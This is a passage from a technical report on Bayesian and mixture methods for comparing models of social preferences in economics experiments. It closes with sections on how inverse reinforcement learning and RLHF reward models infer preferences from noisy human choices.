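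Seven of the eight people look selfish, yet the product favours altruism by 148 to 1. The arithmetic is correct, but the product compares only two hypotheses, that all eight people are selfish and that all eight are altruists. Under either hypothesis, each person can have her own γ and λ, but everyone must share one model. H's choices are almost impossible if she is selfish, so the first hypothesis fails. The comparison omits the most plausible explanation, that H is an altruist and most of the others are selfish.

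Lopsided results like these are common when one model is a special case of the other. With Bland's 78 choices, for example, BIC can favour selfishness by at most 8.8 to 1, a log Bayes factor of only 2.2. The evidence against selfishness from a generous person has no such limit, so one generous person can easily outweigh many selfish people.

### Estimating how common each model is

In 2009 Klaas Enno Stephan and colleagues proposed random-effects model selection, which lets different people follow different models and estimates how common each model is. Suppose a share s of the population is selfish and the rest are altruists. The probability of one person's choices is then s times the marginal likelihood of selfishness plus (1 − s) times the marginal likelihood of altruism. If every value of s was equally probable beforehand, its posterior is proportional to a product with one term per person:

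[s × BF₁ + (1 − s)] × [s × BF₂ + (1 − s)] × …

Here BF is each person's Bayes factor for selfishness. H's is practically zero, so her term is 1 − s. This rules out a population in which everyone is selfish and makes very high values of s less likely. The effect would be the same if her log Bayes factor were −150. For the eight people in the table, the estimated share of selfish people is about 74%.

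Researchers often also report an exceedance probability, the probability that one model is more common than any other in the set. Here it is the probability that s is above one half, which is 91%.

That exceedance probability can be too high, because the method assumes that some model is more common than the rest. In 2014, Lionel Rigoux and colleagues proposed the protected exceedance probability, which allows for the possibility that all the models are equally common. In the example, fixing s at one half makes the choices about three quarters as probable as leaving it unknown. With equal prior odds, the probability that the two models are equally common is 0.427. In that case, each model has a 0.5 chance of counting as the winner, so the protected exceedance probability is 0.573 × 0.910 + 0.427 × 0.5, or 0.735.

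The two measures can differ much more than this. *Aberrant computational mechanisms of social learning and decision-making* (Henco, Diaconescu and colleagues, 2020) compared eight models of how 116 people, most of them psychiatric patients, learned which of two cards was more likely to win. The leading model had an exceedance probability of 0.914 but a protected exceedance probability of only 0.173. If all eight models were equally common, each would get 0.125, so the evidence that this model was the most common was very weak. Together, the two figures imply a probability of about 94% that all eight were equally common.

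### People who choose at random

One of those eight models was random responding, which had a higher marginal likelihood than the overall winner for 16 of the 116 people. A group comparison without a random model would have hidden this, because the winner only has to do well on average.

Random choosers also distort comparisons of preferences. Suppose a ninth person joins the invented group and clicks without reading the screen. The selfishness and altruism models can both fit her choices with λ close to zero, so her log Bayes factor is about 0 and the estimate of s doesn't change. But if the analyst has to assign her to one of these two models, the probability that she is selfish is 74%, only because most of the others are. Adding a coin-flip model lets the analyst classify her as a random chooser instead.

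The parameter estimates for such people are just as unreliable. If λ is near zero, γ has almost no effect on the choices, so its estimate mostly reflects the prior. Henco and colleagues compared parameters between diagnoses, and in such a comparison a group with more random responders could seem to have different motives. They repeated their analyses without the 16 people, and the pattern of results stayed the same.

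### An indicator for each person's model

Random-effects selection usually computes the marginal likelihoods first and then estimates the shares. A hierarchical model with indicators combines these two stages. It includes an unknown, z, for each person, whose value indicates which model she follows. The simulation draws z from the posterior together with the parameters. To estimate the posterior probability that a person follows a given model, the analyst takes the fraction of draws in which her z has that model's value. The model is hierarchical because each person's parameters come from a group distribution, which is estimated from everyone's choices. Extreme estimates based on weak evidence therefore move towards the group's average.

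*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) used this method to compare three utility functions for gambling. Their 18 participants started each of two days with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) and made 312 choices between gambles. On one day, each outcome added or subtracted a fixed amount, and on the other, it multiplied the person's wealth by a factor between about one half and two.

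The difference matters because a multiplicative gamble can look good on average and still ruin people who keep taking it. If heads raises your wealth by 50% and tails cuts it by 40%, the average result is a gain of 5%. But one head and one tail leave you with 1.5 × 0.6, or 90% of what you had. A person who wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over time should therefore maximise the average change in its logarithm on the multiplicative day, and the average change in kroner on the additive day. The three models were:

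- Time-optimal utility, which is linear in wealth on the additive day and logarithmic on the multiplicative day.
- Isoelastic utility, (x^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η), where x is wealth and η (eta) is risk aversion. It is linear at η = 0 and logarithmic at η = 1, and each person has the same η on both days.
- Prospect theory, which values gains and losses instead of total wealth, raises each to a power and gives losses extra weight.

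All three models used the logit rule, with a separate λ for each person on each day, and each person's z started with equal probabilities for the three. For most people, most of the posterior probability was on time-optimal utility, and its protected exceedance probability was 0.976.

This is strong evidence against the two rivals, but neither allowed a person's attitude to risk to change between the days. Isoelastic utility with a separate η for each day would have been harder to beat. Meder and colleagues fitted that model on its own and didn't include it in the comparison. Its most probable values of η were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day, close to the predicted 0 and 1. These estimates support the predicted values more than the 0.976 does.

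The researchers also checked directly whether participants had learned the task. In 24 of the 312 choices, one gamble was plainly better than the other, and they excluded anyone who failed to pick the better one more than half the time.

### Sorting people into types

An indicator chooses among formulas that the analyst has written down. A finite mixture keeps a single formula and looks for groups of people with different parameters. It assumes that the population contains a fixed number of types, each with its own weights and its own λ. The probability of one person's choices is:

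(share of type 1 × likelihood under type 1) + (share of type 2 × likelihood under type 2) + …

The usual way to fit this is to start with a guess for the types, calculate the probability that each person belongs to each type, re-estimate each type from everyone's choices weighted by those probabilities, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. Suppose one type makes up 40% of the population and another 50%, and a person's choices have a log-likelihood of −40 under the first and −43 under the second. The odds that she belongs to the first type rather than the second are 0.4 × e³ to 0.5, or about 16 to 1.

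The analyst estimates the types from the data, so doesn't have to assume beforehand that there is, say, a selfish one. But adding a type always improves the fit. The mixture studies below use the best-fitting parameters instead of averaging over a prior, so they need another way to choose the number of types.

### Three types of student in Zurich

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The many Faces of Human Sociality*, applied this method to the experiment that Bland's participant took part in. The students made the same 117 choices in two laboratory sessions three months apart. Thirty-nine of the choices were dictator games in which the price of helping or hurting the other person varied.

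The other 78 choices added an earlier move by the other person. In one, that person could have taken 530 points and left the student 550, but gave this up to let the student either keep 1,050 and leave 270 or keep 690 and leave 390. A student who leaves more here than in the same choice without the earlier move is rewarding kindness. Other choices began with an unkind move.

Bruhin and colleagues chose three types. With three, nearly everyone clearly belonged to one type, and the types had similar preferences in both sessions. With two or four, the sorting was less clear and the estimated preferences changed a lot between sessions. The table converts the amounts students would pay into α and β. Someone who pays w to give the other person $1 puts a weight of w/(1 + w) on that person's payoff.

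| Type | Share | When ahead | When behind | β | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | Pays 86 cents to give $1 | Pays 19 cents to give $1 | 0.46 | −0.16 |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | Pays 15 cents to give $1 | Pays 7 cents to give $1 | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| Averse to being behind | About 10% | No significant concern | Pays 78 cents to take $1 away | About 0 | Above 0 |

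Reciprocity mattered less than these weights for all three types. The strong altruists rewarded kindness somewhat, while the other two types didn't reward it at all.

A model that assumes everyone has the same preferences yields an estimate of an average person who would pay 33 cents to give $1 to someone worse off. Nobody in the table is much like that. This average person also has no reason to harm someone better off, so the third group's consistent choices count as mistakes under the model.

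Bruhin and colleagues tested the types on new behaviour by using them to predict what the students did in trust games and in games where they could reward or punish someone. The predictions were almost as good as those from a separate set of preferences for each student. They were weakest for the third type, which puts no positive weight on anyone else's payoff. People of this type should never repay trust, but these students did when it wasn't too expensive.

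### Whether anyone is purely selfish

None of the three types is selfish. Bruhin and colleagues checked that their method could detect a selfish type by simulating data that contained one, and it did. They conclude that other-regarding preferences are the rule. Yet Bland's comparison gave a student from the same experiment a 77% probability of being selfish.

The two results are compatible. Bland's data were consistent with a γ of up to about 0.3, and a moderate altruist has a γ of 0.15 when ahead and 0.07 when behind, so this student could easily be a moderate altruist. A mixture also describes types rather than individuals, so if a few people in the middle group have a γ of zero and others have 0.25, the method can still group them into one type with a value in between.

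Other experiments do find selfish people. Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026), in *I Choose For You*, asked people to give up their own money to provide lotteries or delayed payments for someone else. They report a significant fraction of selfish participants, in the same range as the figure of about 25% that Fisman and colleagues found in 2007.

Differences in prices may explain part of the disagreement. The 23% of Andreoni and Miller's students who kept everything never faced a price below a quarter of a point for each point given, so someone willing to give up only 0.15 points would have looked selfish. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that a purely selfish type may disappear once helping is cheap enough. If so, the share of people classified as selfish depends on the lowest price in the experiment.

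The shares also depend on who takes part. None of the Zurich types dislikes both being ahead and being behind. But Bruhin and colleagues cite a study of 3,500 people in a German internet panel in which roughly two thirds disliked both. They suspect they got their own result because all their participants were university students.

### Types with a Kantian concern

Adding a term to the utility function also changes the types. *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2024) adds κ, the weight on what would happen if the other person acted the same way, to Fehr and Schmidt's α and β. The 136 participants, mostly students at Tilburg University, played 18 games involving cooperation, trust and unfair offers, and made decisions for both roles in each.

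In a 2021 draft, van Leeuwen and Alger described two types, one averse to inequality and the other spiteful, both with a Kantian concern. The published version allows for two or three types. In *Social preferences or moral concerns*, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) refitted the model to 96 of the same participants and were also uncertain whether there were two or three types.

| Number of types | Share | α | β | κ |
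| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 100% | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| Two | 61% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| | 39% | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.19 |
| Three | 29% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| | 33% | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.22 |
| | 38% | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.19 |

In the one-type model, people seem not to care about being ahead (β = −0.01). The three-type model separates this average into people who dislike being ahead and a larger group who enjoy it. The spiteful type is almost identical in the two-type and three-type models, so choosing between them only affects whether the remaining 61% of people are treated as one group or two.

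Two criteria for choosing the number of types give different results. Both use entropy, which is zero when each person is assigned to one type with certainty and grows as the assignments become less certain. Entropy was 4.0 with two types and 13.5 with three. The normalized entropy criterion divides entropy by the improvement in log-likelihood over a single type. It is 0.02 for two types and 0.07 for three, and lower is better, so it favours two. The integrated completed likelihood adds entropy to BIC as a further penalty. It is 3,851 for two types and 3,809 for three, and lower is again better, so it favours three. The third type raises the log-likelihood by 37, which more than offsets the penalties for its extra parameters and the less certain assignments.

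Two types are safer for sorting individuals into groups, but three describe the choices better, and the three types are predicted to behave differently. In a dictator game, the first type should give away nearly 40% of the money, the second 10% and the third, spiteful type nothing. In an ultimatum game, the generous first type and the spiteful third type should both reject some low offers. In this model, only someone with a positive α ever rejects money, because if everyone rejected such offers, they would all get nothing. A higher κ then makes that person reject slightly better offers too.

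The size of these predictions is less convincing. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe use separate estimates for each person to predict that people will on average reject offers below about 3% of the money, but an earlier experiment they cite found a threshold of about 33%. They therefore treat the exercise as qualitative.

Every type has a positive κ, but Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe made this more likely by keeping only people whose individually estimated κ was between 0 and 1. Van Leeuwen and Alger allowed negative values in the main sample of the original study and still found a Kantian concern in every type.

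A more direct test is to change how easily people can imagine being in the other role. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, did this with a choice like selling a defective product, a "lemon". The seller already has more money than the buyer, and selling earns her G but costs the buyer L. In some rounds, participants knew they were the seller. In others, they decided before learning their role, knowing from the instructions that both roles were equally likely.

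If a seller who knows her role doesn't think about the reverse case, she sells when G/L is at least β/(1 − β). When she might be either person, her Kantian concern raises the threshold to (β + κ)/(1 − β). With β = 0.2 and κ = 0.3, the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.625, so she makes a sale that earns her $10 and costs the buyer $20 only if she knows she is the seller. Choices made before the roles are known give only the second threshold, and many combinations of β and κ produce the same one, so the analyst needs both kinds of round to separate β from κ.

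As the theory predicts, participants sold less often when they didn't know their role, and Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe report positive and significant estimates of κ. But this method assumes that β stays the same in both kinds of round. If thinking about both roles makes people more sympathetic to the buyer, their β rises and the analysis counts the increase as κ.

The experiment also varied the wording. Half of the choices used the words "buyer", "seller" and "sell", and the other half had the same payoffs but called the options X and Y. Participants chose the selfish option more often under the market wording, and the estimates of β and κ differed between the two versions, sometimes by a lot. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe take this as a sign that people may have different preferences in markets than in other settings. If so, a person's type could depend on how an experimenter describes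 the choice.

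## Testing whether the choices can tell the models apart

A model comparison always produces a ranking, even if the experiment could never have separated the models. Model recovery tests for this problem. The analyst simulates choices from a known model, runs the comparison on them, and checks how often that model wins.

### Recovering a known model

The test has five steps:

1. Take one of the candidate models and draw its parameters, including λ, from a realistic range.
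2. Simulate a person who follows that model through the same rounds as the real participants.
3. Fit every candidate to the simulated choices and record which one wins.
4. Repeat this many times, then do the same for each of the other models.
5. Tabulate how often each model wins for each true model.

Psychologists call the resulting table a confusion matrix. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities*, for example, builds one from 200 simulated participants per model.

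In a small example that can be solved exactly, the candidates are selfishness, altruism with γ = 0.5, and inequality aversion with α = 0.5 and β = 0.375, all with λ = 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the analyst knows these values and picks the model with the highest likelihood. In one design, the participant chooses between (10, 2) and (8, 8) ten times. In the other, the participant makes that choice five times and chooses between (8, 8) and (8, 14) five times.

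| Design | True model | Selfishness wins | Altruism wins | Inequality aversion wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One question, ten times | Selfishness | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| | Altruism | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| | Inequality aversion | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Two questions, five times each | Selfishness | 93% | 4% | 4% |
| | Altruism | 1% | 99% | Under 1% |
| | Inequality aversion | 1% | Under 1% | 99% |

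In the first design, the altruist and the inequality-averse person both gain exactly one unit of utility from (8, 8), so their choice probabilities are identical and the comparison can do no better than chance at telling them apart. The second design separates them almost perfectly with the same number of choices, though it is slightly worse at identifying selfish people.

The result also depends on how noisy the simulated people are. At λ = 0.2, the second design correctly identifies a selfish person only 53% of the time and each of the other two types 58% of the time. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) therefore recommends simulating data with parameters in the range estimated from the real data.

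A confusion matrix gives the probability that altruism wins if the person is an altruist. An analyst with real data needs the probability that the person is an altruist if altruism wins, which Wilson and Collins tabulate in an "inversion matrix". This second probability also depends on how common each type is. If 80% of people are selfish and 10% follow each of the other models, a verdict of altruism in the second design is right only 77% of the time, because the small share of selfish people who are misclassified comes from a much larger group.

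Recovery tests often give mixed results. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* compares 12 models of how people perceive the timing of their actions and the effects of those actions. Its recovery test distinguished the Bayesian models from the others well, but sometimes mistook one Bayesian model for another. With results like these, it is safer to report which family of models fits best than to pick a single model within it.

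Recovery can also help choose the scoring rule. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) works like BIC but adds a penalty of 2 per parameter instead of ln n. *The Consistency of Prior Movements Shapes Locomotor Use-Dependent Learning*, a study of walking, tried both on simulated data from two models and found that AIC distinguished the models better.

A related test, parameter recovery, checks whether the fitted parameters match the ones used in the simulation. Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 learners who each chose 1,000 times between two slot machines. The fitted λ was most accurate when the true value was between 1 and 10. They also suggest checking whether the fitted parameters are correlated when the true ones aren't. In preference data, this check would reveal the trade-off between λ and γ, in which a careless selfish person looks like a careful altruist. Even a successful test shows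 only how well the fitting works in the best case, because real people don't follow any of the candidate models exactly.

### 526 utility functions for 73 students

Stanley and colleagues applied a recovery test to the search through 526 utility functions mentioned earlier. The data came from 73 undergraduates, who took part online for course credit. In each round, one student chose between two divisions of points and another predicted the choice. The four payoffs were whole numbers from 1 to 5, drawn at random, which gives 625 possible rounds. Each student gave about 120 responses, some as chooser and some as predictor, and had eight seconds for each.

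The researchers built the functions by switching 17 settings on or off. One setting adds a weight on the other person's payoff, another gives envy and guilt separate weights, and another raises the terms to a power. Many combinations are redundant or meaningless, so only 526 functions remain. They fitted each function to each student's choices, added up the log-likelihoods and ranked the functions by BIC.

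The winner has seven parameters. It values option A, compared with option B, at:

a(x_A − x_B)^p + b(y_A − y_B)^q − α × max(y_A − x_A, 0)^r − β × max(x_A − y_A, 0)^r

Here a and b are the weights on the chooser's and the other person's payoffs, and p, q and r are exponents. To see which features helped in general, the researchers compared pairs of functions that differed in a single setting.

| Setting switched on | Average change in BIC (negative is better) |
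| --- | --- |
| Exponents | −1,303 |
| Separate weights for being behind and ahead | −473 |
| A weight on the other person's payoff | −448 |
| A term for the gap between the two people | −203 |
| Payoffs measured from a reference point of 3 | +441 |
| Only the smaller or the larger payoff counts | +630 |
| Ratios of payoffs instead of differences | +894 |

These averages are a poor guide to building a function. Using each option's payoffs instead of the differences between options improved BIC by 515 points on average, but the winning function uses differences. Fixing the weight on one's own payoff at 1 worsened BIC by 484 points on average, but the median change was a slight improvement.

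The classic functions ranked low. Andreoni and Miller's constant elasticity form came 255th, linear altruism 273rd, Fehr and Schmidt's inequality aversion 292nd, and Bolton and Ockenfels's model 454th. But these ranks may be weak evidence against them. The best function with one parameter is purely selfish and raises the chooser's own payoff to a power. The constant elasticity form, as the researchers fitted it, reduces to the same preferences when all the weight is on the chooser, so it should fit at least as well, but its published BIC implies a log-likelihood about 197 lower. Perhaps the search missed the best parameters, or a limit on the fitted temperature prevented a better fit.

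### Counting the parameters

A bigger problem with the ranking is that the published AIC and BIC penalize the winning function for only seven parameters. Each student has their own seven, so the function has 7 × 73 = 511 fitted parameters. Stanley and colleagues define k as the number of free parameters but give no reason for counting the seven once rather than once per student. Counting them once would make sense if all 73 students shared the same values. In *Identify the Best Model*, a tutorial on fitting social utility functions, Galvan (2023) instead multiplies the parameter count by the number of people when calculating AIC for a whole dataset.

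The correction is easy to calculate from the published log-likelihoods. The last three columns below were calculated for this report and aren't in the paper. BIC also needs a sample size, and the published scores imply about 6,880 responses in total, or 94 per student. It isn't obvious which number to use when each student has their own parameters, so the table shows BIC calculated with each. Lower scores are better.

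| Parameters per person | Log-likelihood | Published BIC | AIC, charged per person | BIC, charged per person (n = 94) | BIC, charged per person (n = 6,880) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −3,274 | 6,557 | 6,694 | 6,880 | 7,193 |
| 2 | −2,932 | 5,882 | 6,156 | 6,528 | **7,155** |
| 3 | −2,764 | 5,555 | 5,967 | **6,525** | 7,464 |
| 4 | −2,657 | 5,350 | **5,899** | 6,642 | 7,895 |
| 5 | −2,628 | 5,301 | 5,987 | 6,916 | 8,482 |
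| 6 | −2,597 | 5,248 | 6,071 | 7,186 | 9,065 |
| 7 | −2,526 | **5,113** | 6,073 | 7,374 | 9,567 |

When the penalty for parameters is applied per person, BIC favours two or three parameters and AIC favours four. Functions with eight or nine parameters do worse. The table covers the whole search because functions with the same number of parameters receive the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't change which of them is best.

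The best functions with fewer parameters closely resemble the classic ones. With two parameters, the best is x^p + γy^p, which is linear altruism with curved payoffs. With three, it is Fehr and Schmidt's formula with curved payoffs. The best four-parameter function has separate weights on the two payoffs, a single weight for inequality in either direction, and a shared exponent.

Adding a useless parameter shows how much the BIC penalty matters. If each student gets one extra parameter that has nothing to do with their behaviour, fitting it to the noise in their choices typically raises their log-likelihood by about half a point. Over 73 students, that improves BIC by about 73 points before the penalty is applied. The published penalty is 8.8 points, so the useless parameter would seem to improve the score by about 64 points, far more than the paper's 10-point threshold for a decisive difference.

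The correct penalty may be even higher. According to a footnote, the researchers fitted choices and predictions separately, which would give each student two sets of parameters. The penalty would then double, and AIC would favour three parameters.

However, applying the full penalty for each person's parameters may be too harsh. BIC in effect assumes a vague prior for each student, although the other 72 students' choices are good evidence about which parameter values are plausible. A hierarchical model would use that evidence, and its marginal likelihood would be a better basis for the comparison. Under any of these penalties, there is strong evidence for some concern about the other person's payoff, since adding it to the selfish function raises the log-likelihood by 342. The evidence for a separate exponent on each term is much weaker.

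### Why the recovery test didn't reveal the problem

For their recovery test, Stanley and colleagues simulated 73 people who followed the winning seven-parameter function, with parameters based on the real students' estimates. They then fitted all 526 functions to between 4 and 124 rounds per person. According to the text, the true function always came first with more than 76 rounds. The threshold in the figure caption is 16, which they didn't test but which is halfway between two numbers they did, 4 and 28. The students gave 94 responses each, which is above both thresholds but not far above 76.

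The test shows that the procedure can find a complex function when the true function is complex. A procedure biased towards complexity would also pass it. To detect such a bias, the researchers would have to simulate people who follow a function with two or three parameters and check whether a function with more parameters wins. They write that they varied the true function but concentrated on the winning function, and they report results only for that one.

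The nine-parameter function contains the true one, but its failure to win may not be reassuring, because its extra parameters seem to be redundant. They give separate weights to gains and losses relative to the other option, and with two options, a gain from choosing A is the same as a loss from choosing B. In the real data, they raised the total log-likelihood by only 0.3, less than even useless parameters should have added by fitting noise. The seven-parameter function may therefore be, in effect, the most flexible one of its kind in the set.

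Parameter recovery was less successful. The researchers simulated 60 choices per person and correlated the true parameters with the fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.90 for the best three-parameter function but 0.63 for the winning function. In the winning function, the correlations were 0.83 for the weight on one's own payoff and 0.86 for the weight on the other's, but below 0.4 for two of the three exponents.

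### Nine to one, or three to one

The average weight in the winning function was 0.68 on the chooser's own payoff and 0.05 on the other person's. Stanley and colleagues conclude that a typical person values their own payoff about nine times as much as a stranger's. They got this figure by leaving out everyone with a negative weight on either payoff and averaging the ratio of the two weights across the remaining 30 students. For the same 30, the weight on the chooser's own payoff averaged 0.755 of the sum of the two weights, which is a ratio of about three to one. The average ratio is higher because a few students put almost no weight on the other person's payoff, which makes their ratios enormous.

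With the average estimates for all 73 students, a one-point difference in the chooser's own payoff counts about 14 times as much as a one-point difference in the other person's, and a four-point difference counts about 7 times as much. The ratio depends on the size of the difference because the two payoffs have different exponents, so neither ratio is an exchange rate like γ. Both ratios leave out guilt, which adds to the concern for the other person when the chooser is ahead.

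Guilt also makes it harder to interpret the negative weight that about a third of the students put on the other person's payoff. The paper describes these students as sadistic or spiteful, but one with a slightly negative b and the average β of 0.26 may still give up points to help someone who has less. About 11% put a negative weight on their own payoff, which the paper interprets as masochism or self-sacrifice. Some of them may have been clicking at random, since a random clicker's estimated weight is as likely to be negative as positive. The students weren't paid for their points, so they lost no money by clicking carelessly.

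### Choosing the most informative question

Random payoffs avoid the worst designs, but they also waste rounds on questions that all the models answer in the same way. In adaptive design, a computer chooses each question for the person in front of it, based on her answers so far. The usual criterion is the expected information about which model is true:

I = Σ p(m) Σ p(c | m) × log₂[p(c | m) / p(c)]

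The outer sum runs over the models m and the inner sum over the possible choices c. Model m's current probability is p(m), and p(c | m) is the probability it gives to choice c, averaged over its unknown parameters. The average of p(c | m) across models, weighted by p(m), is p(c). The double sum is the mutual information. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) uses it and explains that the same approach also works for estimating parameters.

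Suppose two models are equally probable, and one gives a choice a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. Then p(c) is 0.5 for either answer, and the question yields 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or 0.53 bits. A question whose answer showed for certain which model was right would yield one bit. If the models give the same probabilities, the ratio inside the logarithm is always 1 and the question yields nothing, however uncertain the answer is, as when both models predict 50%.

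With the three models from the recovery example, all equally probable, the choice between (10, 2) and (8, 8) yields 0.26 bits and the choice between (8, 8) and (8, 14) yields 0.48, so the computer presents the second choice first. If the woman takes (8, 14), the probability of altruism rises to 64% and that of inequality aversion falls to 3%. Repeating the same choice would then yield 0.256 bits, slightly less than the 0.262 from the choice between (10, 2) and (8, 8). The computer therefore switches to that choice, which better separates altruism from selfishness.

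Daniel Cavagnaro, Jay Myung and colleagues proposed this use of mutual information for models in cognitive science in 2010. Debajyoti Ray, Colin Camerer and colleagues developed a related adaptive method for theories of choice between gambles. Researchers can also use the same criterion to choose an entire experiment in advance. Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018), in *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, collected data on five versions of a simple game in which players have incomplete information. They compared the version with the highest expected information to versions that experts had picked, and report that optimising the design lowered the cost of choosing between the models. A simple model of learning from rewards explained the players' behaviour best, and the standard game-theoretic prediction was inadequate.

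The calculation depends on the priors. If the analyst expects γ to be near 1 but it is near 0.1 for most people, the computer will choose questions that are informative about values of γ that few people have. *Knowing what to know* (2023) examines how the choice of prior changes the behaviour of adaptive designs. Payment can also be a problem, because a participant who realises that her answers affect later questions may answer strategically to get more profitable ones.

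Adaptive design also chooses questions only by how much the candidate models' predictions disagree. If all the models make the same mistake, the method gives no priority to questions that would reveal it.

### When every candidate is wrong

A model can win the comparison, pass a recovery test and still describe people badly, because both procedures involve only the models the analyst proposed. Wilson and Collins recommend simulating choices from the fitted winning model and comparing them with the real ones, using simple summaries that don't depend on any model. For a preference experiment, a good summary is how often people give at each price, separately for those who are ahead and those who are behind.

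In two of Charness and Rabin's games, a sacrifice cost the chooser 100 units and gave the other person 400, so linear altruism predicts the same rate of sacrifice in both, whatever γ and λ are. But 16 of 22 people made the sacrifice when it left the two players level, and only 12 of 36 did when it left the chooser behind. If the true rate were the same in both games, a gap this large would appear in fewer than 1% of simulated experiments. Linear altruism therefore fails this check even if it beats the selfish model, and the failure suggests adding a lower weight on the other person's payoff when the chooser is behind. The gap could also come from differences between the participants, since the two groups were in different cities.

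This kind of check works only if the analyst thinks of the right summary. A more general test is to train a flexible machine-learning model, such as a neural network, to predict the choices without any theory of preferences. If this model predicts held-out choices much better than the best utility function does, the choices contain some regularity that the function doesn't capture.

For Bland's participant, coin-flipping scored −54.1 on the 78 choices and selfishness scored −39.9 when each choice was held out in turn. If a network trained on the other participants scored −36, selfishness would account for 14.2 of the 18.1 points known to be predictable, or 78%. If the network scored −39.5, there would be little left for a better utility function to explain, at least within what the network could predict.

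Stanley and colleagues make a similar calculation, but they set the upper limit by giving each student whichever of the 526 functions fits that student best. The single winning function closes 95% of the gap between chance and this limit. Yet when they allowed two functions, 37 of the 73 students were better described by the second, which measures payoffs from the midpoint of 3. The limit also misses anything that all 526 functions leave out. For example, the students met the same partners repeatedly, but none of the functions includes what a partner did in an earlier round.

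In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a language model they fine-tuned on more than 10 million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised cognitive models in nearly every experiment they compared. Choices that such a model predicts well and a theory doesn't can help researchers improve the theory. But some of the model's advantage may be unrelated to preferences. If people tend to click the option on the left or repeat their last response, a flexible model will learn the habit, and the analyst should add it to the error rule instead of the utility function.

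## How AI systems infer rewards from imperfect human choices

An AI system that learns from people's choices also has to separate preferences from mistakes, and it then acts on the result. The general problem is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and the system learns behaviour that maximises it. In the inverse problem, the system starts with observed behaviour, such as a person's driving, and looks for a reward function that explains it.

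### Bayesian reward inference

In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir approached this problem with Bayes' rule. Their method has the same parts as a preference model for the dictator game: a set of candidate reward functions, a prior over them and an error rule. The error rule is the logit:

P(action) is proportional to exp(λ × Q)

Q is the total reward the person can expect if she takes the action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. It replaces the utility of a single option because an action is often worthwhile only for what it leads to. For example, a driver may turn into a slow side street to reach a motorway. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes λ as the degree of confidence in the person's ability to choose the best action.

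There are usually too many possible reward functions to check one by one, so Ramachandran and Amir used a random walk that visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. They also showed that a system minimises its expected loss by optimising the average of these rewards, as *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains.

The random walk, like the posterior draws in Bland's comparison, doesn't require the marginal likelihood, but an analyst would need it to compare models of human error. An analyst can therefore easily use Bayesian inference to learn what a person wants while assuming the logit rule without testing it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent method of this kind, still uses the standard logit.

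Calculating the posterior requires a lot of computation. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) notes that researchers had typically applied Bayesian methods only to rewards built from a few hand-picked features. It uses comparisons between pairs of behaviours to scale these methods up.

### The logit rule in language-model training

Developers also use comparisons to train language models to give answers that people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two replies to the same prompt. The developer fits a reward model to these choices, usually a neural network that gives each reply a score, and then trains the language model to write replies that score highly.

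The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) rewrites each strength as e^r, where r is the score. The probability then becomes:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

This is the logit rule with λ set to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also equates the two, and describes reward-model training as maximum-likelihood estimation of a choice model.

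Fixing λ instead of one of the weights does no harm if everyone's choices are equally noisy, but it is a stronger assumption when people differ. Suppose two labellers agree on how much better one reply is than another, but the careful labeller picks the better reply 95% of the time and the careless one 65%. With λ fixed at 1, their choices imply score gaps of 2.9 and 0.6 when fitted separately. Pooling equal numbers of choices from each gives a gap of 1.4, which is wrong for both. If the careful labeller judged only medical answers and the careless one only poems, the reward model would make quality seem far more important in medicine than in poetry.

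Labellers can also want different things. The survey points out that pooling their comparisons doesn't recover a neutral "human preference", because the scores depend on whose choices the developer collected and how the model combines them.

The scores have no natural zero either. Adding 10 to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, rather than by its raw scores. Another assumption is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says this doesn't always hold in practice.

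### When the assumed precision is too high

A few serious mistakes can dominate what an AI system infers about someone's preferences if it assumes people rarely make them. Suppose a navigation app records 20 trips. On 18 of them, the driver takes a toll road that saves 3 minutes and costs 50 cents. On the other two, she misses the exit and ends up on a free road that takes 10 minutes longer but saves her $2.

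The app considers two reward functions. In the first, the user is hurried and gains one point for each minute saved. In the second, she is thrifty and gains one point for each dollar saved. The evidence depends on the λ that the app assumes.

| Assumed λ | Bayes factor |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4.6 to 1 for hurried |
| 0.25 | 12 to 1 for hurried |
| 1 | 22 to 1 for thrifty |
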